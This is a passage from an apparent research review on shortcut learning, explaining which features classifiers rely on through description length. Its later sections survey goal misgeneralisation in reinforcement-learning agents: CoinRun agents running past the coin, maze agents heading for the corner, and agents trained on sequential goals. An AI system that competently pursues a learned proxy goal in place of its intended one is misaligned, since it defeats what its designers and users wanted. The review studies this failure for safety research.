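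The range depends on the complexity and accuracy of the models. If the shortcut had only 0.05 excess bits per label, the robust model would need 30,000 examples to overtake it. If the robust model took more than about 18,700 bits to describe, it would never give the shortest total description, and the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the environment-specific cues at about 66,000 examples.

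By the same arithmetic, the background rule's average loss of 0.20 on Waterbirds is about 0.29 bits per label, or roughly 1,370 bits for the whole training set. A perfect rule based on the bird would therefore be worth learning only if it took fewer than 1,370 extra bits to describe. Memorising the exceptions wouldn't help, because listing which 240 images are exceptions also takes about 1,370 bits. Unlike the largest-margin calculations, the compression account doesn't treat distinctive images as easier to memorise, so it may underestimate how long a shortcut survives in a large network.

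### Estimating the cost of a model

Writing out a network's weights is a very inefficient way to describe it. The networks that Marty and colleagues trained have about 853,000 weights, which would take some 27 million bits at the usual precision. Their whole image collection has only 280,000 labels of one bit each, so by this measure, describing one of these networks would take far more bits than it could save on the labels.

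They instead use prequential coding, which Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and training procedure. The sender transmits the first label, both train on it, and she uses the resulting network to encode the next label. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels. He can then train the final network himself, so she never has to send the weights.

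The early networks predict badly, so the early labels take more bits than they would with the final network. The sum of these extra bits is the estimated cost of the model:

L(p) ≈ Σ [log₂ p_N(label i) − log₂ p_i(label i)],

where p_i is the network trained on the examples before example i, and p_N is the final network. On a graph of the loss on the next example, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

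Suppose a new label takes 1 bit on average for the first 100 examples, 0.6 bits for the next 100, 0.3 bits for the next 200, and 0.1 bits from then on. Counting only the bits above the final 0.1 per label, the model takes 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.2 = 180 bits. If the network needed ten times as many examples at each stage, the model would take 1,800 bits. Retraining after every example would take far too long, so researchers retrain at a few increasing dataset sizes and encode the labels in blocks.

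Blier and Ollivier used the method to encode the labels of the MNIST digits in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original length, with an eight-layer convolutional network that reached 99.5% accuracy.

By this definition, a model is simple if a given network learns it from few examples. Unlike the length of the shortest program, this measure can reflect amplification, because the measured complexity falls if amplification lets a network learn a feature from fewer examples. However, the estimate combines the model's complexity with the inefficiency of the training procedure. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) notes that prequential coding gives the true complexity only when it compresses the data and the model together well.

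### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, which a network has to classify as below 5 or as 5 and above. The core feature is the digit's shape. The images come from two environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed. Some datasets also have a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge of the image. Each environment has its own bank of random watermark patterns, so a network that memorises the patterns can identify an image's environment.

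The researchers set up two scenarios:

- **Shortcut against robust feature.** Three quarters of the images come from one environment and there is no watermark. The digit always gives the right label. Colour gives the right label 75% of the time, so the best rule based on colour alone still needs 0.81 bits per label. The account predicts that the network will use colour on small datasets and the digit on larger ones.
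- **Robust feature against environment-specific cues.** The environments are equally common, so colour alone carries no information about the label. The researchers flip 15% of the labels, which limits the digit to 85% accuracy and 0.61 bits per label. The colours follow the flipped labels, so a network that recognises the environment can read every label from the colour without error. To do this it has to memorise 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each environment. The account predicts that the network will use the digit until the dataset is large enough to justify memorising them.

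In the watermark scenario, colour and watermark are useful only together, like the inputs to the XOR feature that networks made little use of in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments. This is part of why the environment-specific model is hard to learn.

To estimate a score for each model, the researchers trained networks on data in which they had shuffled all features except those the model uses. They also included partly trained versions, because a network may learn a digit's rough shape before the details of handwriting. They used the candidate with the lowest score at each dataset size as the prediction.

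They then trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on datasets of many sizes, starting from random weights each time. For the conflict tests, they built test sets in which only the digit, only the colour or only the watermark predicted the label. These tests are milder than putting a waterbird in a forest, because the other features become uninformative but don't systematically predict the wrong label. They also shuffled one feature at a time and recorded how far accuracy fell.

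The networks switched features at close to the predicted dataset sizes. In the first scenario, they switched from colour to the digit as the dataset grew. In the watermark scenario, they relied on the digit most at intermediate sizes, then shifted to the environment-specific cues as the dataset grew further. Collecting more data can therefore be counterproductive for someone who wants the network to use the digit.

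### How well the predictions fit

The researchers repeated the comparison while varying how well colour predicted the label, how many labels they flipped, and how many watermark patterns each environment had. The observed switching point was the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

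The direction of each effect follows from the formula. A noisier colour cue needs more bits per label, so the network should stop relying on it sooner. Flipping more labels makes the digit less accurate, so the network should switch to the environment-specific cues sooner. The digit rule needs 0.08 bits per label with 1% of labels flipped and 0.47 with 10% flipped. If the number of bits needed to describe each model stayed the same, the switch should happen with about one-sixth as much training data.

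A larger bank of watermarks means the environment-specific model takes more bits to describe, which should delay the switch. The paper's derivation and main text also put the switch later when a feature is more complex, but one figure caption puts it earlier, almost certainly by mistake. In the invented example, doubling the environment-specific model's description length to 40,000 bits would move the switch from 950,000 to 1,950,000 examples.

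The high correlation of 0.976 shows only that the predicted and observed sizes rise and fall together. The researchers' plot is better evidence that the predicted sizes are about right, because its points lie near the line of equality. The prediction also depends on the network, since it uses learning curves from the same kind of network trained on one feature at a time. The experiment therefore tests whether those separate curves predict the outcome when the features compete. The answer wasn't obvious beforehand, because if gradient starvation were strong in these networks, they should have kept the shortcut for longer than the separate curves implied.

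The apparent effect of dataset size may also come from the length of training. Marty and colleagues stopped each run after three passes through the data without enough improvement. With batches of 64, three passes are about 30 updates on 640 images and 3,000 updates on 64,000. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and relied mainly on the digit only later in the same run. A run that stops early is therefore more likely to end while the network still relies on colour. Marty and colleagues used the same stopping rule to estimate the costs, so it could have affected the predictions and the observations in the same way.

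The benchmark is narrow. The digits are real handwriting, but the researchers added the colours and watermarks. They also kept the images and networks small because each estimate requires training many networks from scratch. They acknowledge that features of ordinary data overlap, interact and only partly predict the label.

### Gradual changes

The networks changed gradually, but the account predicts a jump at each switching point, because its candidate models use separate features and the best one takes over completely. Marty and colleagues suggest that near a switch the best model may be a hybrid that has learned part of the complex feature and still gets some information from the simple one.

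Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, developed a similar account that allows for mixtures. In one of their experiments, a transformer sees a sequence of coloured balls drawn from one of D urns and has to predict the next ball. It can memorise the contents of every urn, or it can estimate the proportions from the balls it has seen so far. Estimating is simpler and works for new urns. Memorising is more complex but predicts better for the urns used in training. The researchers calculate the odds in favour of memorising as

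log odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the loss that memorising saves, and ΔK^β is the extra complexity cost of memorising. They fit the constants α, β and γ to the transformer's behaviour. The predicted output is an average of the two strategies, weighted by these odds.

The formula predicted the transformers' outputs closely with only three fitted constants, reaching a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. For intermediate numbers of urns, the networks estimated first and memorised later, which resembles the switch from digits to watermarks. Adding urns delayed memorisation. Wider networks memorised more readily, and the fitted complexity penalty fell with width. If the same is true of image classifiers, larger networks may start to use environment-specific cues at smaller dataset sizes.

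Weighted averaging alone doesn't explain gradual changes. In the invented example, the gap between the shortcut and the robust model shifts by 0.28 bits with each new example. If the odds depended directly on that gap, they would go from about 1,000 to 1 for the shortcut to 1,000 to 1 against it within about 70 examples. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can produce a slower change because in it, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, at a rate they fit to the network.

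### When more data doesn't help

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested how dataset size affects which feature a network uses, with a different kind of feature. Each feature is a string of bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make the feature harder to learn, and random errors make it less predictive. In one experiment, one feature had 8 bits and was 85% predictive, while the other varied in length and predictivity. With at least 80,000 examples, both a fully connected network and a transformer learned to use the better feature in every case, which agrees with the compression account.

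In that experiment, Paren increased the number of training steps in proportion to the dataset size, so the transformer had enough time to learn. When he fixed the number of steps at 10,000, more data could make the transformer less accurate. The table shows its accuracy on a single error-free feature of 18 bits.

| Training examples | Fixed steps: training | Fixed steps: test | Scaled steps: training | Scaled steps: test |
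|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples and a fixed number of training steps, the transformer couldn't fit its training data, so the problem was slow optimisation, not memorisation. Increasing the steps in proportion to the data solved this at 18 bits but didn't fully remove the slowdown at 22 bits. There, training accuracy fell from 90.4% with 24,000 examples to 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps, though test accuracy rose from 59.7% to 70.2%.

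Paren also combined five easy features, each 60% predictive, with one perfectly predictive feature. With 8,000 examples, neither network learned to use the perfect feature when it was 10 bits or longer, except when the easy features had only 2 bits each. A continuous supply of new examples helped the fully connected network but often made the transformer worse. The compression account does not model this, because it assumes the learner finds the model that compresses the data best. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights and a different learning rate, so the comparison between architectures is only rough.

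The source of the extra data matters too. *When More is Less* (2023) describes how adding X-rays from a second hospital can create the same shortcut that the pneumonia detector used, which is to predict from the hospital an X-ray came from. The paper reports that many models trained on the combined data used this shortcut and had lower worst-group accuracy than models trained on data from one hospital.

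The formula shows why this can happen. Suppose that 10% of scans from one hospital and 40% from an equally large second hospital show the disease. Identifying the hospital then saves about 0.09 bits per label if the model has no other information. If describing how to recognise the hospital takes 500 bits, the shortcut gives a net saving after about 5,500 scans. Adding the second hospital's scans can still help overall if the first hospital had too few diseased patients for a network to learn what the disease looks like.

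### Description length in language models

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) predates Marty and colleagues' work in using prequential description length to predict which features networks would use. The researchers trained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. They used 20 such pairs of features and varied the share of training sentences in which the shortcut appeared without the core feature.

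For each pair, they divided the description length of the shortcut by that of the core feature. A higher ratio means that the core feature is easier to extract relative to the shortcut. They then found the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to classify almost perfectly. This share tended to fall as the ratio rose, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The ratio usually predicted the share better than either feature's description length alone. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same ratio to models trained with a reward.

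These results suggest that relative description length matters in networks much larger than those in the digit experiment. They don't test the effect of dataset size, and Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that models use a feature because it is easier to extract.

### Whether pretraining lowers the threshold

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining a network on broad data, before training it for a specific task, should reduce the amount of new data needed to learn a robust model, because the pretrained network already contains much of the structure that such a model needs. They didn't test this, since all their networks started from random weights.

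The effect would also depend on which other models pretraining makes shorter to describe. In the invented example, if pretraining cut the robust model's description length from 1,000 bits to 300, the robust model would overtake the shortcut at about 700 examples instead of 3,200. But if pretraining also cut the environment-specific model's description length from 20,000 bits to 5,000, the robust model would lose its advantage at 235,000 examples instead of 950,000.

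In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide some indirect evidence that the amount of training data changes which feature a model prefers. They pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model on sentences in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature, such as the presence of "the", predicted the label equally well. When no examples contradicted the surface feature, only the public version often relied on the grammatical feature, and even it frequently relied on the surface feature. The models pretrained on 1 billion words generally switched to the grammatical feature when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples contradicted the surface feature. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed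 between 0.3% and 1%.

However, most of the models could already classify sentences by the grammatical features when no surface feature competed with them. They needed much less pretraining data to be able to learn a feature than to prefer it. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) similarly reports that most of the fall in the description length of linguistic features happens within the first 100 million words. If a shorter description length for the grammatical feature were enough, the preference should also have appeared with less data. The preference may depend on how that length compares with the surface feature's, which the paper's measurement doesn't capture. The part of the description length that comes from the model, which is the part the pretraining hypothesis concerns, also showed no consistent downward trend across tasks.

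*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) finds that pretraining can help a network extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but does not help with failures caused by biases in the training data. The paper suggests combining pretraining with a small dataset for the final task, which could be easier to clear of shortcuts than a large one.

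## Which cue a reinforcement-learning agent pursues

A classifier gives wrong labels when a shortcut it relies on stops working, but a reinforcement-learning agent may continue to act skilfully and end up in the wrong place. Such an agent typically controls a character through thousands of levels of a video game, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. If the rewarded object is always in the same corner, or is always yellow, the agent can earn the reward by going to that corner or to anything yellow.

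### Competence and goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement-learning agents. An agent misgeneralises its goal when it still acts competently after a distribution shift but earns little reward, because its behaviour fits a different goal from the intended one. The paper distinguishes this from a loss of competence, in which the agent gets stuck, runs into enemies or does nothing sensible. A competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause.

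To make the distinction precise, the researchers compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through a level:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed rule for reacting to each observation, without a goal. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in testing is low and p_agent(τ) is larger than p_device(τ) on average. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require the network to contain anything like a plan.

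The definition was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of scripted path. A path that always went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of only 0.07. The formula can therefore separate clear cases. A video game has far too many possible goals to add up, so researchers use simpler signs of competence, such as whether the agent avoids enemies and gets somewhere quickly.

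Goal misgeneralisation has two preconditions. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent's skills to work in new levels, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions and fail elsewhere. A goal other than the intended one must also earn a high reward in training but not after the shift. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet in realistic tasks. If they are right, the goal an agent pursues depends on what makes one goal easier to learn than another.

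### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically. The character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained agents from screen pixels on 100,000 levels, using a common algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In these levels, going to the coin and going right earned the same reward.

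The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dealt with the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The result was consistent across several random seeds.

The coin still had some influence. An agent that couldn't see the coin would sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would miss it. The trained agents missed it less often than that. Like the networks trained on Waterbirds, they seem to have relied mainly on the shortcut without completely ignoring the core feature.

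When 2% of the training levels were counterexamples with a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin much less often in testing, and a larger share helped more. That 2% was about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, probably too many for an agent to memorise easily, whereas Waterbirds has only about 240 minority images. However, the displaced coins in training came from the same kind of level as the test, so the test situation was no longer unfamiliar. Someone also had to know that the coin's position was the problem, although *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports some success in simple grid worlds with methods that choose training levels by how far the agent falls short of the best possible reward.

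"The end of the level" was too vague a description of what the agents pursued. PPO trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and an actor, which learns from those estimates and chooses the actions. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

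They then changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had followed the same cue, the character would have stopped there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the character reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right. The actor therefore relied on direction, while the critic relied on something about the wall or its surroundings, even though they had trained together as parts of one agent.

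### Corners and keys

In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, and these agents went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly inside a square region in the corner, from 1 to 16 squares wide. Agents trained with larger regions found displaced cheese more reliably, but they continued to use location until the region was quite large. Predictivity alone can't explain this, because the corner only roughly predicted the cheese's position and the cheese itself was a perfect cue. Location must also have been easier to use.

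In another game, the shortcut can be a useful step towards the reward. The agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, but only opening a chest brings a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally they spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to collect keys partly because keys provided a more frequent signal than opened chests.

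### Agents with more than one cue

Describing an agent by a single wrong goal can also be misleading. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analysed one of the maze agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 block of squares. Going to the corner would often have missed the cheese, so training also rewarded this agent for using the sight of the cheese, at least once it was near the corner.

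The researchers tested the agent on about 5,000 new mazes in which the cheese was outside the block. Each maze had a fork where the path to the cheese separated from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it can't have been pursuing only the corner. They then tried to predict the outcome in each maze from three measurements:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
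- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese

The predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the measurements removed a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance from the fork still helped predict the outcome after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which can be large even when the cheese is just behind a wall. The agent therefore seems to go for the cheese when it is visually close and for the corner otherwise. The pattern was mostly the same in more than a dozen agents trained with regions of other sizes. Because the predictions were wrong about 18% of the time, these distances are at best part of what determines which cue the agent pursues.

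Mini and colleagues also looked for the cues inside the network. One layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By inspecting the grids, they found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent relied on these channels, they replaced their values with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

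Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to a chosen part of the maze, but this did not work for every part. Moving the real cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

They could adjust the two cues separately. Subtracting the pattern that the cheese normally adds to the layer made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the corner made it more likely to go there, and doing both at once had both effects. But adding more of the cheese pattern did little to make the agent seek the cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern did little to keep it away from the corner.

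*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines a later layer of the same network, where many channels indicate which way to move. Those directions lead to the cheese when it is in the training region, but often lead to the top right corner when it is elsewhere. The network can thus represent the cheese's position correctly in its middle layers but fail to use it in later ones.

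An agent may also keep following an order of targets that it no longer needs. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent trained on a Procgen game where it had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. In a maze without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it still took the blue key first about 93% of the time. Adding the same constant to every value in one layer made the agent take the green key first in up to 94% of trials, and it could still navigate. Most of these results come from a single saved version of one small network.

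The CoinRun result stands despite these findings, since those agents did run past the coin. But whether an agent follows the cheese or the corner in a given test may depend on where the cheese is, so researchers need to run a conflict test on many layouts before they can conclude much about which cue the agent relies on.

### Yellow gems and red lines

To compare colour and shape as cues, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the line blocked the way to the gem, the agents went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently relying on colour more than shape.

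Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this result by training over 1,000 agents and testing them on more than 10 million episodes. They first found a problem with the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In many trials, the agent therefore couldn't have chosen the red line. The gem was also a slightly different shade of yellow from the yellow line.

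The researchers built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and objects that were always large enough to see. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original, so they could repeat the training 100 times and change only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. They tested each agent on 1,000 new levels. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps on average, while an agent moving at random needed 96, so the researchers could easily tell a change of preference from a loss of competence. An agent on its way to one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

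Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A simple preference for yellow can't explain the shift toward the line, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

The explanation lies in how a computer stores colours. The agent receives three grids of numbers, or channels, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for it in either channel. On a black background, this is what an agent that uses only one of them has to choose from:

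| Channel the agent uses | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both objects visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both objects visible |

When both objects are visible in the green channel, the line looks exactly as the yellow line did in training, while the gem has the wrong shape. An agent that uses this channel should therefore choose a green line over the gem, but the gem over a red line. The same rule would look like a preference for shape in the first case and for colour in the second.

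The textured backgrounds in the first experiments contained unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which probably made some channels more useful than others. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more similar. When agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. Nothing in the task favoured either channel, so which one an agent relied on depended on the random seed.

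If the colour channel explains the original result, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but one preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56). In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the line. A yellow line looks identical to a red one in that channel, so they expected the agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem. The agents split about evenly, and the researchers couldn't say why. The colour channel probably explains much of the preference for the yellow gem, but other properties of the objects must matter too.

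Some agents behaved in ways that hardly any others did. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in only one colour channel. A sample of ten agents would have about a 2% chance of including any particular one-in-512 case. All 512 had the same training procedure, so a careful test of one agent gives limited information about another trained the same way.

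### Training on one goal and then another

Deployed systems are often trained in several stages with different objectives. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined what an agent keeps from an earlier stage. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. They earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

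The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 two-stage agents. They left blue goals out of the second stage as redundant because blue, like red, occupies one colour channel. They also trained agents in mazes containing a distractor, an object that brings no reward, which brought the total to 298 agents.

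During testing, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour (green) or shape (circle or hollow diamond) that had never been part of a goal. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

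probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

These scores are essentially the Elo ratings that chess players use. Twenty-four scores can't fit every possible set of 276 results. For example, no scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would reach more often in the rest. Excluding near ties, 89.7% of the predictions were right. The training hadn't required this consistency, since most of the agents had never had to choose between two objects that both resembled a goal. But the scores come from each agent's own choices, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted those choices from the agent's training.

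To see how training history affected the scores, the researchers averaged them over all objects with a given colour or shape. Agents trained in two stages kept much of what they had learned in the first. Compared with an agent trained only on a red cross, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, in addition to crosses. The two-stage agents showed the same pattern on average.

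When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning of the new one. An agent that trained on another red object before the red cross preferred crosses much less, and red more, than an agent trained on the red cross alone. In the learning curves, reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but sometimes it didn't drop at all, because the agent was already going to objects like the new goal. Such an agent has little left to gain from learning another feature, as in gradient starvation, which could explain why it learned the new feature less well.

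The order of the stages could therefore matter a great deal, but only when the goals shared a feature. Agents trained on more varied features also went to more varied objects.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. The model gives an object the value

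v = φ · Sw,

where w is the list of ten numbers and φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's colour and shape. The saliency matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value, and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. If every feature is equally salient and independent, the value of a red cross is just the number for red plus the number for cross.

In a maze with a single object, the modelled agent reaches it with probability σ(v). Training increases

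J = σ(v) + τ h(σ(v)),

where h is the entropy, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to reach the object or not. The constant τ determines how strongly the entropy term prevents the agent from becoming certain. The gradient is

∇J = (1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ.

It points in the direction Sᵀφ throughout a stage and becomes zero when v equals 1/τ. Training thus raises the goal's value until it reaches this target, and the final numbers are

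new w = old w + [(1/τ − old v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

Geometrically, this projects the ten numbers onto the nearest point where the goal has its target value. The formula assumes that training runs to completion and that there is no distractor, which would add another direction to the gradient.

Suppose all features are equally salient and start with a value of 0, and the target value is 4. An agent first trains on a red cross, whose value has to rise from 0 to 4. Red and cross share the increase equally, so each reaches 2. The agent then trains on a black cross, which already has a value of 2 because it is a cross, so its value has to rise by only 2 more. Black rises from 0 to 1 and cross from 2 to 3, while red stays at 2.

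| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black diamond | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After training to reach the red cross and then the black one, the agent still prefers a red diamond (2) to a black diamond (1). Under the model, an agent in a maze with both diamonds has a 67% chance of reaching the red one, 24% for the black one and 9% for neither. When the training order is reversed, the agent prefers the black diamond.

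The table also reproduces the other findings. Black gains only half as much value after training on the red cross as it would from a fresh start, while cross gains more than it would from either goal alone. When the goals share no feature, as in the last row, training order has no effect. Repeatedly alternating between the red and black crosses would also remove the effect of order, because the values would approach 1⅓ each for red and black and 2⅔ for cross.

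Brown and Young note the similarity to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, an effect psychologists call blocking. In both models, less is learned about a new cue when an old one already predicts the outcome.

### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 adjustable constants once for all 298 agents, then compared the model with simpler versions on all the data. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones. The last column shows how frequently a model correctly predicts which object the agent reaches more often.

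| Model | Loss | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.154 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.156 | 87.1% |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 77.3% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | – |

Knowing only an agent's final goal is not enough to predict what it will reach. Knowing the order of the stages adds very little, even though order has strong effects in the worked example and in some individual agents. The researchers conclude that order explains a small part of the variation and that their model may not fully capture the effect of order. When they excluded the outcome "neither object", the full model's accuracy fell to 79.0%, so some of its success comes from predicting whether an agent will reach either object.

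The model did nearly as well on training histories left out of the fitting, with a cross-validation loss of 0.153 against 0.151 for the matching fit to all the data. A harder test was to fit it only to agents with one stage of training and then predict the preferences of agents with two. Its loss was 0.185, compared with 0.202 for the version that ignores order and 0.264 for the version that uses only the last stage. Order mattered more in this test, which is also closer to how someone might use the model to predict the effect of further training.

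All this evidence comes from toy mazes, one small convolutional network and one reinforcement-learning algorithm, with at most two stages of training. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects defined by one colour and one shape but may not suit more complicated goals.

Another weakness is that the researchers trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers, so a difference between any two of the 298 agents could be due to chance. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages over many agents, but the two-stage agents aren't fully independent. Each of the 12 original agents was the starting point for eight others, so one unusual original could affect all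 eight.

### Colour against shape

The two studies of yellow lines suggest that agents rely mainly on colour, while Brown and Young found that shape usually had more influence. Object size may explain part of the conflict. In the original mazes, the shrunken objects covered one to four coloured pixels, leaving almost no visible shape, whereas each square in Brown and Young's mazes is 16 pixels wide. Size can't be the whole explanation, because shapes were also visible in the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line when the background was textured.

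Brown and Young's detailed results make the conflict smaller. Their agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but their agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The fitted model gives each feature a strength (the diagonal entries of SSᵀ):

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
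| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Three of the four shapes are stronger than any colour, so shape is stronger on average, but the diamond is weaker than both red and blue. When values are measured from zero and the small effects between features are included, the projection formula assigns shape 67% of a red cross's value but only 44% of a red diamond's. Black, the weakest colour, is also the colour of the maze walls, so it does little to distinguish an object from its surroundings.

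These strengths come from the same agents whose behaviour they describe, so they summarise the pattern without independently confirming it. They do suggest that "colour or shape" is too broad a question, because a gem, a line and a cross may differ in strength as much as a colour and a shape do. The answer may also change with the background and the network. Brown and Young used a shallower network than either Langosco and colleagues or Ramanauskas and Şimşek, so the studies differ in architecture as well as objects. Training both networks on the same objects, with many seeds for each, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the architecture.

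## Which cues a policy learns from demonstrations

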